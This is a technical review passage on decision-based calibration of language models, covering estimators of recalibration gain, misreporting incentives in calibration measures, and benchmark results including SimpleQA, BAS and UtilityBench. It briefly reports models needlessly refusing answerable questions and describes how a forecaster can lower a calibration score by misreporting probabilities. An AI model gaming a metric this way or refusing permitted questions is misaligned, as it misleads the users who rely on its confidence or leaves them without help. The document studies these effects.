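A wide bin can hide errors that recalibration would correct. Suppose forecasts of 0.35 and 0.45 are equally common, and it rains on 10% of days with a forecast of 0.35 and 70% of days with a forecast of 0.45. If both forecasts fall in one bin, its observed frequency of rain is 40%, so taking the umbrella looks right for both and the estimated loss is zero. If a recalibration map kept the forecasts apart, the person would leave the umbrella at home at 0.35, which would save 0.2 on those days and 0.1 on average over all days.

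If all the predictions in a bin lead to the same action, merging them can only lower the estimate, apart from sampling noise. But a wide bin can create a false loss when the decision threshold falls inside it. For example, if forecasts of 0.28 and 0.48 are both calibrated and equally common, their pooled frequency is 0.38. Leaving the umbrella at home at 0.28 then looks like a mistake, and the estimated loss is 0.04 instead of zero.

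Narrow bins have too few cases. If a bin holds a single case, the outcome of that case has a recorded frequency of 100%, and the best action appears to be whatever would have been right in hindsight, so every mistake looks correctable. A calibrated model that always gives the best answer and is right 80% of the time would have an estimated loss from miscalibration of 0.2, although recalibration couldn't improve it. If right answers have no loss, putting every case in its own bin makes the estimate equal to the model's average loss.

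The problem shrinks slowly as the number of forecasts in each bin grows. Hu and Wu point out that even a correct forecast of 50% for $T$ fair coin flips produces a measured loss of order $1/\sqrt T$. A user who always bets on heads appears to have chosen badly whenever tails comes up more often. On average, this adds about 0.04 to the estimate with 100 flips and 0.004 with 10,000.

### The kernel estimate

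A kernel estimate has no bins. It infers the frequencies for each case from all the other cases, giving more weight to those with similar output distributions. Tomov and colleagues take theirs from Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*. If $y_i$ is the outcome of case $i$, the estimated frequencies for case $j$ are

$$\hat f(q_j)=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(q_j;q_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i\ne j}k(q_j;q_i)}.$$

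The weight $k(q_j;q_i)$ is the density at $q_j$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities, with parameters $q_i/h+1$. The bandwidth $h$, which Tomov and colleagues set to 0.01, determines how quickly the weight falls with the distance between $q_i$ and $q_j$. With two outcomes and a prediction of 0.8, a case with a prediction of 0.75 gets 44% of the weight of a case at 0.8, and a case at 0.70 gets 5%.

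The estimate for each case leaves out that case, so its own label doesn't count as the truth about it. But if only one other case is close, that case's label determines the estimate, so a kernel can have the same problem as a narrow bin. A large bandwidth merges different cases, as a wide bin does. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that their estimate of calibration error approaches the true value as the number of cases grows, if the outputs have a smooth density and the bandwidth shrinks. Distributions based on 20 samples don't meet the first condition, because every share is a multiple of 1/20.

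### Comparing the estimates with actual gains

No map that uses only the output distribution can reduce the average loss by more than the true TCE. So if recalibration reduces the loss on new cases by more than the estimated TCE, the estimate is too low, unless the gain was due to chance. Tomov and colleagues report the figures needed for this comparison for Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google. The last column shows the reduction in loss on cases not used to fit the map.

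| Task and model | Possible outcomes | Binned TCE | Kernel TCE | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or abstain on SimpleQA, 12B | 2 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.19 |
| Multiple choice on MMLU, 12B | 4 | 0.040 | 0.129 | 0.096 |
| One rating on HelpSteer, 4B | 5 | 0.282 | 0.266 | 0.09 |
| Two ratings on HelpSteer, 4B | 25 | 1.216 | 0.212 | 0.78 |

When there are only two outcomes, the estimates agree with each other and with the gain. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, recalibration raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, more than twice the binned estimate. The standard deviation of accuracy across the five test parts was 2.8 points before recalibration and 1.6 after, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The binned estimate was also below the gain for both Qwen models tested on MMLU.

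Wide bins are a likely explanation. Four answers give 64 bins, and an even subdivision would put every distribution with at least 75% on answer A into one bin. A question with 19 samples for A and one for B would then share a bin with a question that has 19 for A and one for C. Binning treats these two questions the same, while the recalibration map can treat them differently, since even one sample of an answer greatly changes the logarithm of its share.

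For two ratings, the formula gives $4^{24}$ bins, or about 280 trillion. Twenty samples over 25 pairs of ratings can produce only about 1.8 trillion different distributions, so more than 99% of the bins must be empty. Many cases would probably be alone in their bins, which would make the estimate too high. The estimates after recalibration support this explanation. The binned TCE fell from 1.216 to 0.424, a drop of 0.79 that almost matches the gain of 0.78. If sparse bins add a similar amount to both estimates, most of that error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

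The kernel estimate of 0.212 for two ratings is clearly too low, and it rose to 0.299 after recalibration even though the loss fell. This may be because the kernel gives practically no weight to a case whose samples include an answer missing from the samples of the case under study. With 25 possible answers, many cases may have no usable neighbours. If the software then returns zero for every frequency, all actions appear equally good and the case adds nothing to the estimate.

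The 12B model's kernel TCE on questions with several correct answers also looks impossible, because it is 1.036 while the total loss is only 0.60. This loss is never negative, so recalibration can't reduce it by more than 0.60. The two figures may be on different scales, for instance if one is an average over questions and the other over candidate answers.

For one rating, both estimates are about three times the gain. The estimates may be too high, or the fitted map may miss much of the possible improvement, and we can't tell which from these figures.

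### The difference in loss on held-out cases

A safer check is to fit a recalibration map on some cases and measure how much it reduces the task loss on others. Let $\hat f$ be the fitted map. On $n$ held-out cases with outcomes $y_i$, the average reduction is

$$\widehat\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(y_i,\delta_\ell(q_i)\big)-\ell\big(y_i,\delta_\ell(\hat f(q_i))\big)\Big].$$

This estimate uses only actual outcomes and the losses from two sets of actions, so it doesn't require estimating the frequencies for each held-out case. The TCE is the expected reduction in loss from the ideal map, which no other map can beat, so $\widehat\Delta$ is on average no higher than the TCE. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) suggests the same kind of estimate for calibration errors based on any proper scoring rule.

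The map must be fitted without the held-out labels. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use this approach for a wide class of calibration errors and point out that fitting and evaluating on the same cases biases the estimate upwards. They also prove that even in a very simple setting, no unbiased estimator exists. In tests where they knew the true error, their held-out estimator was among the most accurate of 17 methods for problems with two outcomes, and the most accurate of five for problems with more than two.

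Suppose recalibration changes the answers to 200 of 1,000 held-out questions. It corrects 120 wrong answers, spoils 40 right ones and replaces 40 wrong answers with other wrong ones. The error rate falls by $(120-40)/1000=0.08$. Each question contributes a difference of 1 if its answer was corrected, −1 if it was spoiled and 0 otherwise, and the standard error of these differences gives a 95% interval of about 0.056 to 0.104. This interval is narrower than one computed by treating the two accuracies as separate estimates. The 800 unchanged answers all have a difference of 0, so a user who already has a recalibration map needs labels only for the other 200.

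The lower end of the interval is evidence that recalibration could reduce the decision loss by at least that much. The upper end isn't an upper bound on the TCE, because a better map might reduce the loss further. Temperature scaling, for instance, never changes the most probable answer, so it gives a difference of zero under exact match however miscalibrated the model is. A user can try several maps, but should choose among them using the fitting cases. Choosing the one with the largest held-out gain, or replacing negative results with zero, would bias the estimate upwards again.

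With cross-validation, the maps share most of their fitting cases, so an interval that treats the differences as independent is only approximate.

### How many labelled cases are enough

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite number of labelled cases is enough to estimate the CDL in general, even with two outcomes. The proof uses a single task with a threshold of 1/2, so the result holds even when the task is known in advance.

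As in the earlier proof about many classes, nobody can tell whether each outcome is a fresh draw or always the same for a given forecast until some forecast repeats. When forecasts are spread finely and evenly between 1/4 and 3/4, the decision loss is zero if outcomes are fresh draws. If each forecast always has the same outcome, a user with 0–1 loss is wrong 37.5% of the time, and the ideal map would remove every error.

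Nobody could learn that ideal map either, so Gopalan and colleagues ask how much a user could gain from the best map in a limited family. The number of cases needed to estimate this gain depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of forecasts for which the maps can produce every possible pattern of acting and not acting. The VC dimension is 1 for maps that never decrease, because a user who follows such a map and acts at one forecast also acts at every higher one. Estimating the possible gain to within $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many different forecasts there are. If the maps can lead the user to act in up to $r$ separate ranges of forecasts, the number of cases grows in proportion to $r$.

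The task remains impossible even if the map must change gradually. Such a map can still move back and forth just above and below the threshold, so the VC dimension is infinite.

These results support using isotonic regression when there are two outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, given enough cases, it finds a map that does almost as well as the best never-decreasing map in every bounded task, so its gain on held-out data is a good estimate of what any such map could achieve. They leave the problem with many outcomes open. When a language model's forecasts come from 20 samples and two possible answers, the forecasts repeat, so a user can estimate even the unrestricted ideal map.

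### Jumps at the threshold

The decision loss can change abruptly when a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose a system gains 1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and answers when at least half of its 20 samples agree. For some questions exactly 10 agree, but the answer is right only 20% of the time. The system answers these questions and loses 0.6 on average compared with abstaining. If one fewer sample agreed, it would abstain and lose nothing. A user can check how much this affects the estimate by drawing new samples and repeating the calculation at nearby thresholds.

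No estimator removes these jumps. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove that an error must be discontinuous if it is low for calibrated forecasts and also limits how much any user can lose compared with acting on the base rate, as the U-calibration error and CDL do. The forecasts of 0.499 on wet days and 0.501 on dry ones are an example, because they differ only slightly from a calibrated 0.5 but have a much larger error.

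Making small random changes to the forecasts can reduce the harm, because errors near a threshold then no longer line up with the outcomes. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) analyses a method of this kind from research on privacy. If the original forecasts are within an average distance $\varepsilon$ of calibrated ones, the decision loss after the random changes is at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in every bounded task, and no other method can guarantee a better rate.

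### When misreporting lowers the error

A forecaster may get a lower measured error by not reporting the true probabilities. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) found this problem in several existing measures. Qiao and Zhao give an example for U-calibration in which the chance of rain is 20% on half of the days and 80% on the other half. A forecaster who knows this can lower the expected error by reporting 40% and 60% instead.

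The advantage comes from sampling noise. Suppose that 50 out of 100 days have a 20% chance of rain, and it rains on 13 of them. A user with a threshold of 0.21 who trusts the honest forecaster leaves the umbrella at home on those 50 days and loses $13\times0.79\approx10.3$. The loss from taking it on all 50 days would have been $37\times0.21\approx7.8$, so following the forecasts looks like a mistake. The other forecaster's 40% leads this user to take the umbrella on all 50 days. Users with thresholds above 0.4 still leave it at home, but that would look like a mistake only if rain were more than twice as common as expected. Over $T$ days, the honest forecaster's total error is of order $\sqrt T$, while the other's is almost zero because of the exaggerated uncertainty.

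The CDL does detect this trick, because the misreported forecasts are those of the 0.4/0.6 predictor, which has a CDL of 0.2. But Qiao and Zhao prove that for every error with the two properties above, including the CDL, misreporting lowers the error in some situations.

Their proof sets the true probabilities one day at a time, all extremely close to 1/2. After a wet day, all later probabilities are slightly higher than that day's, and after a dry day they are slightly lower. Some threshold therefore lies above every wet day's probability and below every dry day's. A user with this threshold who trusts the honest forecasts is wrong every day, so the total error grows in proportion to $T$. A forecaster who says 50% every day has a total error of order only $\sqrt T$.

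Such a sequence requires probabilities chosen with unlimited precision. Qiao and Zhao show that the conflict largely disappears if each day's probability includes some random variation. They propose subsampled step calibration, which takes a random subset of the days and adds up the differences between outcomes and forecasts for all forecasts below a cutoff. The measure is the largest such total over all cutoffs. An honest forecaster's error is within a modest factor of the lowest achievable, plus a small additive term. The measure still limits every user's loss relative to the base rate.

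The incentive to misreport arises because these measures use the worst task, which is determined after the outcomes are known. A forecaster judged by the total loss in one task fixed in advance can't lower the expected loss by misreporting, because the task induces a proper scoring rule.

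## What experiments on language models found

Acting on the ideally recalibrated distribution is optimal, but in practice users have only a fitted recalibration map. Tomov and colleagues measured how much this map improves the answers of four open models: Google's Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4 and 30 billion. These models date from 2025 and are small by 2026 standards.

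### Tasks and baselines

The experiments covered eight tasks, two of which use the same data:

| Dataset | What the model does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, one rating | rates a response's correctness from 0 to 4 | distance from the human rating |
| HelpSteer, two ratings | also rates its helpfulness | sum of the two distances |
| STSB | rates how similar two sentences are, up to 5 | distance from the human rating |
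| MMLU | chooses one of four answers | 1 if wrong |
| When2Call | calls a tool, asks for more information or abstains | 1 if wrong |
| SimpleQA and TriviaQA | answers a factual question or abstains | −1 if right, 1/3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining |
| MAQA | lists all the correct answers to a question | wrong inclusions and omissions |

The researchers followed the procedure described earlier, with 20 samples per question, a Dirichlet map, MBR decoding and five-fold cross-validation. One of the five baselines was MBR decoding on the raw distribution. The other four choose text directly. They are greedy decoding; ancestral sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability; beam search, which keeps several partial texts and returns the most probable result; and contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are more probable under a stronger model than under a weaker one.

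Tomov and colleagues name their data sources but don't report how many cases they used from each. The accuracies vary between the five test parts about as much as one would expect with a few hundred cases in each. The sizes matter because the map for two ratings has 650 parameters, and anyone copying the method needs to know how many labels it takes to fit them.

### How much the answers improved

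The table gives the score of raw MBR decoding, then the score after recalibration. Lower is better for errors, and higher is better for accuracy and for the answer-or-abstain score, which is the average gain per question.

| Task | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, one rating (error) | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.90 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.76 | 0.78 → 0.72 |
| HelpSteer, two ratings (error) | 2.03 → 1.25 | 1.89 → 1.26 | 2.06 → 1.27 | 2.11 → 1.21 |
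| STSB (error) | 1.07 → 0.80 | 1.01 → 0.65 | 1.33 → 0.68 | 1.18 → 0.67 |
| MMLU (accuracy) | 64.6% → 67.1% | 80.1% → 89.7% | 77.9% → 83.1% | 78.5% → 88.3% |
| When2Call (accuracy) | 51.1% → 60.6% | 68.9% → 74.4% | 73.0% → 74.1% | 74.6% → 78.6% |
| SimpleQA (gain) | −0.20 → 0 | −0.19 → 0 | −0.18 → 0 | −0.07 → 0.03 |
| TriviaQA (gain) | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| MAQA (errors) | 0.74 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.51 | 0.87 → 0.72 | 0.54 → 0.49 |

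The recalibrated answers also beat the four other baselines, except on TriviaQA with Qwen 3 30B, where ancestral sampling and beam search scored 0.47. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since it doesn't cover those four baselines.

The gains on sentence similarity and two ratings are far larger than the variation between test parts, but the gains on one rating are not. For example, the error for Qwen 3 30B fell by 0.06, while the standard deviation between parts was 0.07 before recalibration and 0.05 after. The average difference within each part would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report it. The error fell for all four models, which is somewhat reassuring.

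The most surprising result is on MMLU, where recalibration removed nearly half of the errors of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 30B using only the number of votes for each letter. This is possible only if the letter with the most votes is often wrong in a predictable way, so that a different letter is usually right for the same pattern of votes. A bias towards certain positions in the list of options could cause this. Shuffling the options would show whether the gain depends on their order.

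On HelpSteer, the map raised low ratings and lowered or kept high ones, and it never led to a rating of 4. Tomov and colleagues conclude that the model can't reliably recognise responses that deserve a 4. This doesn't follow, because under absolute error the best answer is the median. If human raters give 45% of a group of responses a 4, 30% a 3 and 25% a 2, the best answer is 3, even though 4 is the most common rating. Answering 3 gives an expected error of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for answering 4.

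Before recalibration, models rating both correctness and helpfulness tended to give them the same score. Human ratings of the two were less closely related, and recalibration brought the models' answers closer to the human pattern. The joint map can use the whole distribution over pairs of ratings, while a separate map for each rating could use only that rating.

The baselines do not include one that ignores the model, such as giving every response the same rating. Such a baseline would show how much of the gain comes from information from the model and how much from learning which ratings are common. A model whose ratings are worse than a constant rating can improve a lot just by moving towards that constant.

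### Where the gain comes from

The full method changes the probabilities and then chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss. To separate these steps, Tomov and colleagues also took the most probable answer from the fitted Dirichlet map, whatever the loss. They also replaced the Dirichlet map with temperature scaling or the decision calibration algorithm of Zhao and colleagues. These are the results for Qwen 3 30B:

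| Method | One rating | Two ratings | STSB | MMLU | When2Call | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distribution, MBR | 0.78 | 2.11 | 1.18 | 78.5% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Temperature scaling, MBR | 0.77 | 2.04 | 1.18 | 78.5% | 74.6% | −0.10 |
| Decision calibration, MBR | 0.77 | 1.23 | 0.70 | 81.4% | 75.6% | 0.03 |
| Dirichlet, top answer | 0.78 | 1.37 | 0.70 | 88.3% | 78.6% | 0 |
| Dirichlet, MBR | 0.72 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 88.3% | 78.6% | 0.03 |

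On sentence similarity, taking the top answer of the fitted map gives 0.48 of the total reduction of 0.51, and on two ratings it gives 0.74 of 0.90. On one rating it gives no reduction, and the whole improvement comes from choosing the answer to suit the loss. The same is true of the other three models on that task, where the top answer was never better than raw MBR.

For MMLU and When2Call, the two Dirichlet rows are identical because the most probable answer is also the best one when every mistake has the same loss. In these cases, the method amounts to training a logistic regression classifier on the logarithms of the model's answer frequencies. On MAQA, it is also a classifier, which decides whether to include each candidate. This is still calibration, but the gain in accuracy would be the same even if the classifier's probabilities were wrong, as long as its top answers stayed the same.

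The comparison with the top answer only partly supports Tomov and colleagues' claim that calibrating the distribution is better than learning to predict the answer directly. They trained the direct predictor with cross-entropy and then used its most probable answer, which is the wrong choice when the loss is a distance. A rule trained to minimise absolute error would be a fairer comparison. It might do as well as the calibrated distribution on that loss, though it would need retraining for a different one.

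Decision calibration did better than the table suggests. It beat the Dirichlet map in six of the 32 combinations of task and model and tied in another six, four of them on SimpleQA. Its wins include one rating with Gemma 3 4B (0.70 against 0.73), two ratings with both Gemma models, and TriviaQA with the smallest Gemma and the largest Qwen model. All these margins are small compared with the variation between test parts. The Dirichlet map has a clear advantage on MMLU for three of the models, and decision calibration slightly lowered the accuracy of Qwen 3 4B on both MMLU and When2Call. The Dirichlet map is therefore the better default here, but the paper goes too far in calling it consistently the best.

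### TCE and ECE as predictors of the gain

Recalibration requires labeled data, so a user who could predict how much it would reduce the loss could decide whether the labeling is worthwhile. Tomov and colleagues plotted each model's TCE and ECE before recalibration against the loss reduction that followed. On almost all tasks, models with a higher TCE had a larger reduction, while the ECE was mostly unrelated to it.

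Their figures for sentence similarity show how close the match can be:

| Model | Binned TCE | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Binned TCE matches the gains poorly on MMLU. Gemma 3 4B has the highest binned TCE of the four models, 0.085, but the smallest gain, 2.6 percentage points. Wide bins distort the binned estimates, and the kernel estimates don't fix the problem for this model.

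Some agreement between TCE and gain is expected, because both use the same loss and the same labelled cases. Anyone with those labels can fit a recalibration map and measure the gain directly. The stronger conclusion is that the ECE, high or low, is not a good basis for predicting whether recalibration will improve decisions.

### When the best decision is always to abstain

On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the recalibrated versions of both Gemma models and Qwen 3 4B abstained on every question. Their scores rose from about −0.2 to 0.

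Answering is worthwhile in this task if the answer has at least a 25% chance of being right. If a system answers every question and is right 10% of the time, its average gain is $0.1-0.9/3=-0.2$. The raw models behaved much like this. Often at least a quarter of their samples agreed on an answer, but this agreement was poor evidence that it was right. The fitted map lowered every predicted probability of being right to below 25%, so MBR decoding always abstained.

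This decision is better, but the models can answer no more questions than before, and a user could get the same score by never asking them anything. Recalibration removed the loss from trusting the models too much. The remaining loss is refinement loss, because no level of agreement among the samples identified a group of questions worth answering.

Qwen 3 30B had such a group, and its score rose to 0.03. A system could, for example, get this score by answering a tenth of the questions and getting 47.5% of those right. Always abstaining is therefore a useful baseline. By that standard, recalibration made one of the four models useful for this task and showed that the other three should not answer.

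Raw MBR decoding was the worst method on SimpleQA for all four models. With Gemma 3 4B it scored −0.20, while ancestral sampling scored −0.10. Ancestral sampling avoids some errors by luck, because its one random answer sometimes falls outside the most common group, which counts as abstaining. Raw MBR decoding relies fully on the stated probability, which is far too high, and answers whenever it reaches 25%. Choosing by the task loss can therefore do harm when the probabilities are wrong.

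### Scoring confidence at every threshold

The loss for these questions comes from Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, whose title is short for Behavioral Alignment Score. For a user with threshold $t$, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of being right is at least $t$. Tomov and colleagues fixed $t$ at 0.25, whereas BAS averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model that states a confidence $s$ answers for every user with $t\le s$, so its score for one question is

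$$\int_0^s 1\,dt=s\ \text{ if right},\qquad -\int_0^s\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=s+\ln(1-s)\ \text{ if wrong}.$$

The expected score is $s+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its derivative is zero when $s=p$, so stating the true probability is best. Errors made with high confidence are very expensive:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
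| 0.9999 | 1.00 | −8.21 |

Wu and colleagues cap the confidence at 0.9999 because the score for a wrong answer has no lower limit.

BAS averages evenly over $t$, but its penalty for a wrong answer grows with $t$. On the threshold tasks with costs $c$ and $1-c$, BAS gives each task a weight of $1/(1-c)$. Log loss gives a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$, so the two are almost the same near $c=1$, but only log loss puts extra weight near $c=0$. Using BAS therefore means assuming that some users consider a wrong answer hundreds of times as bad as a right one is good. Wu and colleagues allow other weights for users with known needs.

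They tested 12 models that were mostly released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. Each model gave an answer and stated its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. On multiple-choice medical questions, all 12 had positive scores. On SimpleQA all had negative ones, with an ECE between 49% and 84%. A few results show how BAS differs from the usual measures:

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | BAS |
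|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, SimpleQA | 19.4% | 68.1% | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium, SimpleQA | 20.2% | 68.8% | −1.26 |
| GPT-4o, AIME mathematics problems | 11.7% | 73.8% | −5.06 |
| GPT-oss-120b, AIME mathematics problems | 75.0% | 7.2% | 0.57 |

Llama and Mistral have nearly the same accuracy and ECE and rank their answers about equally well, but Llama's score is much lower because it gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. This matters to a user with a very high threshold, who would act on 99% confidence but not on 90%. A user with a threshold of 50% would act on both, so the difference doesn't affect them.

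Scores also depended on how the models were asked for their confidence. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one, raised its score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25. Wu and colleagues compared methods on five models, and this one gave the best score for each, but none of those scores was positive.

### What recalibration recovered

Wu and colleagues then recalibrated the confidence of five models on SimpleQA by isotonic regression, fitting on 1,000 questions and testing on another 1,000. The ECE fell from 61–89% to 2–6%, and BAS rose to about zero. The last column below gives the expected BAS if each model's stated confidence in every answer equaled its accuracy in the main benchmark.

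| Model | Accuracy | Raw BAS | Recalibrated BAS | BAS with one constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The recalibrated scores are about what the constant would achieve. Recalibration removed the harm from overconfidence, but the models' stated confidence contained little information about which answers were right. The always-abstain result was similar, though it came from different models and a different way of measuring confidence.

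For GPT-oss-120b, 50 labelled questions were enough to raise BAS from −0.66 to about zero, and even ten raised it to −0.07. So few were enough partly because learning that a model is right about 12% of the time takes far fewer cases than learning in detail how its accuracy varies with its stated confidence.

Asking a model to reconsider its answer needs no labels, but the effect is uneven. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model, on 532 yes-or-no questions in 11 subject areas. The model first had to answer every question, and then could abstain after checking its own reasoning. The share of questions it answered wrongly with at least 80% confidence fell from 21% to 6%, but it answered only 57% of them.

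The average squared error, with a fixed loss of 0.25 for abstaining, fell by 0.10 on medical statistics and rose by 0.06 on technical standards. The raw model's squared error in each area predicted well where self-checking helped, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The entropy of its stated confidence, which can be computed without labels, had a correlation close to zero. To predict where self-checking will help, a user therefore needs some labelled cases from each area.

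### Errors with unequal costs

BAS varies the penalty for an error between users but not between questions, although a wrong drug dose is usually worse than a wrong date in a quiz. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 15,000 questions and gives each its own error penalty $L$. Half have an answer, and a model should refuse the rest, for instance because they lack necessary information or assume something false.

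To score the questions by harm, several language models compared them in groups of four and picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model used these choices to order the questions and give them scores from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1 and a median that the researchers set at 2. On a sample of 1,500 questions, this order had a rank correlation of 0.71 with one based on the judgments of 25 graduate students.

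A right answer gains 1, as does refusing a question that should be refused. Refusing a question that has an answer loses $C_R$, which Lei and colleagues set to 2 because the user then has to seek help elsewhere. If a question has an answer and the model's attempt is right with probability $p$, the model should give it when

$$p-(1-p)L\ge -C_R,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\ge\frac{L-C_R}{1+L}.$$

With $C_R=2$, the threshold for answering is 50% at an error cost of 5 and 97% at the highest cost in the set. The threshold is zero at a cost of 2 or less, so a model that knew the question had an answer should always guess. In practice, a model must also judge whether an answer exists. If there is a 50% chance that one does, refusing has an expected value of $0.5-0.5\times2=-0.5$. At an error cost of $L=2$, answering is then worthwhile only if the answer has at least a 50% overall chance of being right.

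The main measure, UtilityAUC, ranks responses by a score such as the model's confidence. It keeps the highest-scoring responses, replaces the rest with refusals, and averages the benefit over every possible number of responses kept. It then rescales the average to between 0 and 1. In the main comparison, however, the score was 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal, so those results reflect the models' choices to answer or refuse, not how well calibrated their probabilities were.

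Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, many of them from 2026, with extended reasoning switched off or set as low as possible:

| Model | Accuracy where an answer exists | Refusals where required | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

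GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy of all 20 models but scored slightly below the older GPT-5, because it answered more questions that it should have refused. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest overall score. One question was which of four drugs was best for a patient, given only the patient's age, sex and hand tremors. GPT-5.6 Sol named a drug, while Gemini refused. Gemini was too cautious on another question, about cocktails, which it refused even though the supplied text contained the answer.

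This ranking depends on the assumed penalty for a needless refusal. It changed little for values of $C_R$ between 0.5 and 4 but more from 8 upwards, where GPT-5.6 Sol improved relative to more cautious models. The ranking also depends on the mix of questions. Half of the benchmark's questions call for a refusal, so a service that receives few unanswerable questions would benefit less from Gemini's refusals than these results suggest.

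More reasoning raised accuracy for all four models tested, but also led them to answer more questions they should have refused. UtilityAUC rose from 0.699 to about 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Luna and fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5. In the prompting test, a simple instruction to answer only when confident and sufficiently informed raised the scores of all four models. An instruction to weigh the consequences of an error did better than this only for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some models in the triage study had responded well to an explicit cost ratio in the prompt, but here the models also had to estimate the cost themselves.

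The model's stated confidence did contain useful information. On 3,000 of the questions, ordering responses by confidence rather than by whether the model answered or refused raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.065. Lei and colleagues used confidence only to order responses. A natural next test would be to recalibrate it and apply the threshold for each question's penalty.

### Evidence from newer models

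Tomov and colleagues measured their gains on Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Later studies tested stronger models, but they examined the models' stated confidence or refusals and did not recalibrate a whole distribution over answers.

Calibration has improved in some newer models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ECE fell from 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.069 for Opus 4.6, and from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344. These figures involve no task loss, so they don't show how much a user with a particular decision would still gain from recalibration. A lower ECE does limit that gain, which for losses between 0 and 1 is at most twice the ECE of the probabilities the user acts on.

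King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, applied BAS to agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model MiniMax-M3. On average, they succeeded at 73% of software repair tasks, 39% of business workflow tasks and 49% of tasks using specialised skills. A user usually has to decide after a single run whether to accept the result or check it.

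The method has another language model, either GPT-5.6 Sol or Qwen 3.8 27B, break the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims. It finds evidence for each claim in the record of the run, estimates the probability that each is true and multiplies the probabilities. If success requires five claims to be true and each has a 90% probability, the overall confidence is 59%. Multiplying assumes that the claims are independent given the record, so the result can be too low if they tend to be true or false together.

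This method scored better on BAS, squared error and ECE than asking for a single confidence and several other baselines, on all three sets of tasks. It needs no labelled runs, and the best version costs 4 to 7 cents per estimate. One baseline used the probability that a different model assigned to the agent's final action. It appeared well calibrated but, much like a constant forecast, was hardly better than chance at telling successful runs from failures, so it would be little help to a user deciding which runs to check.
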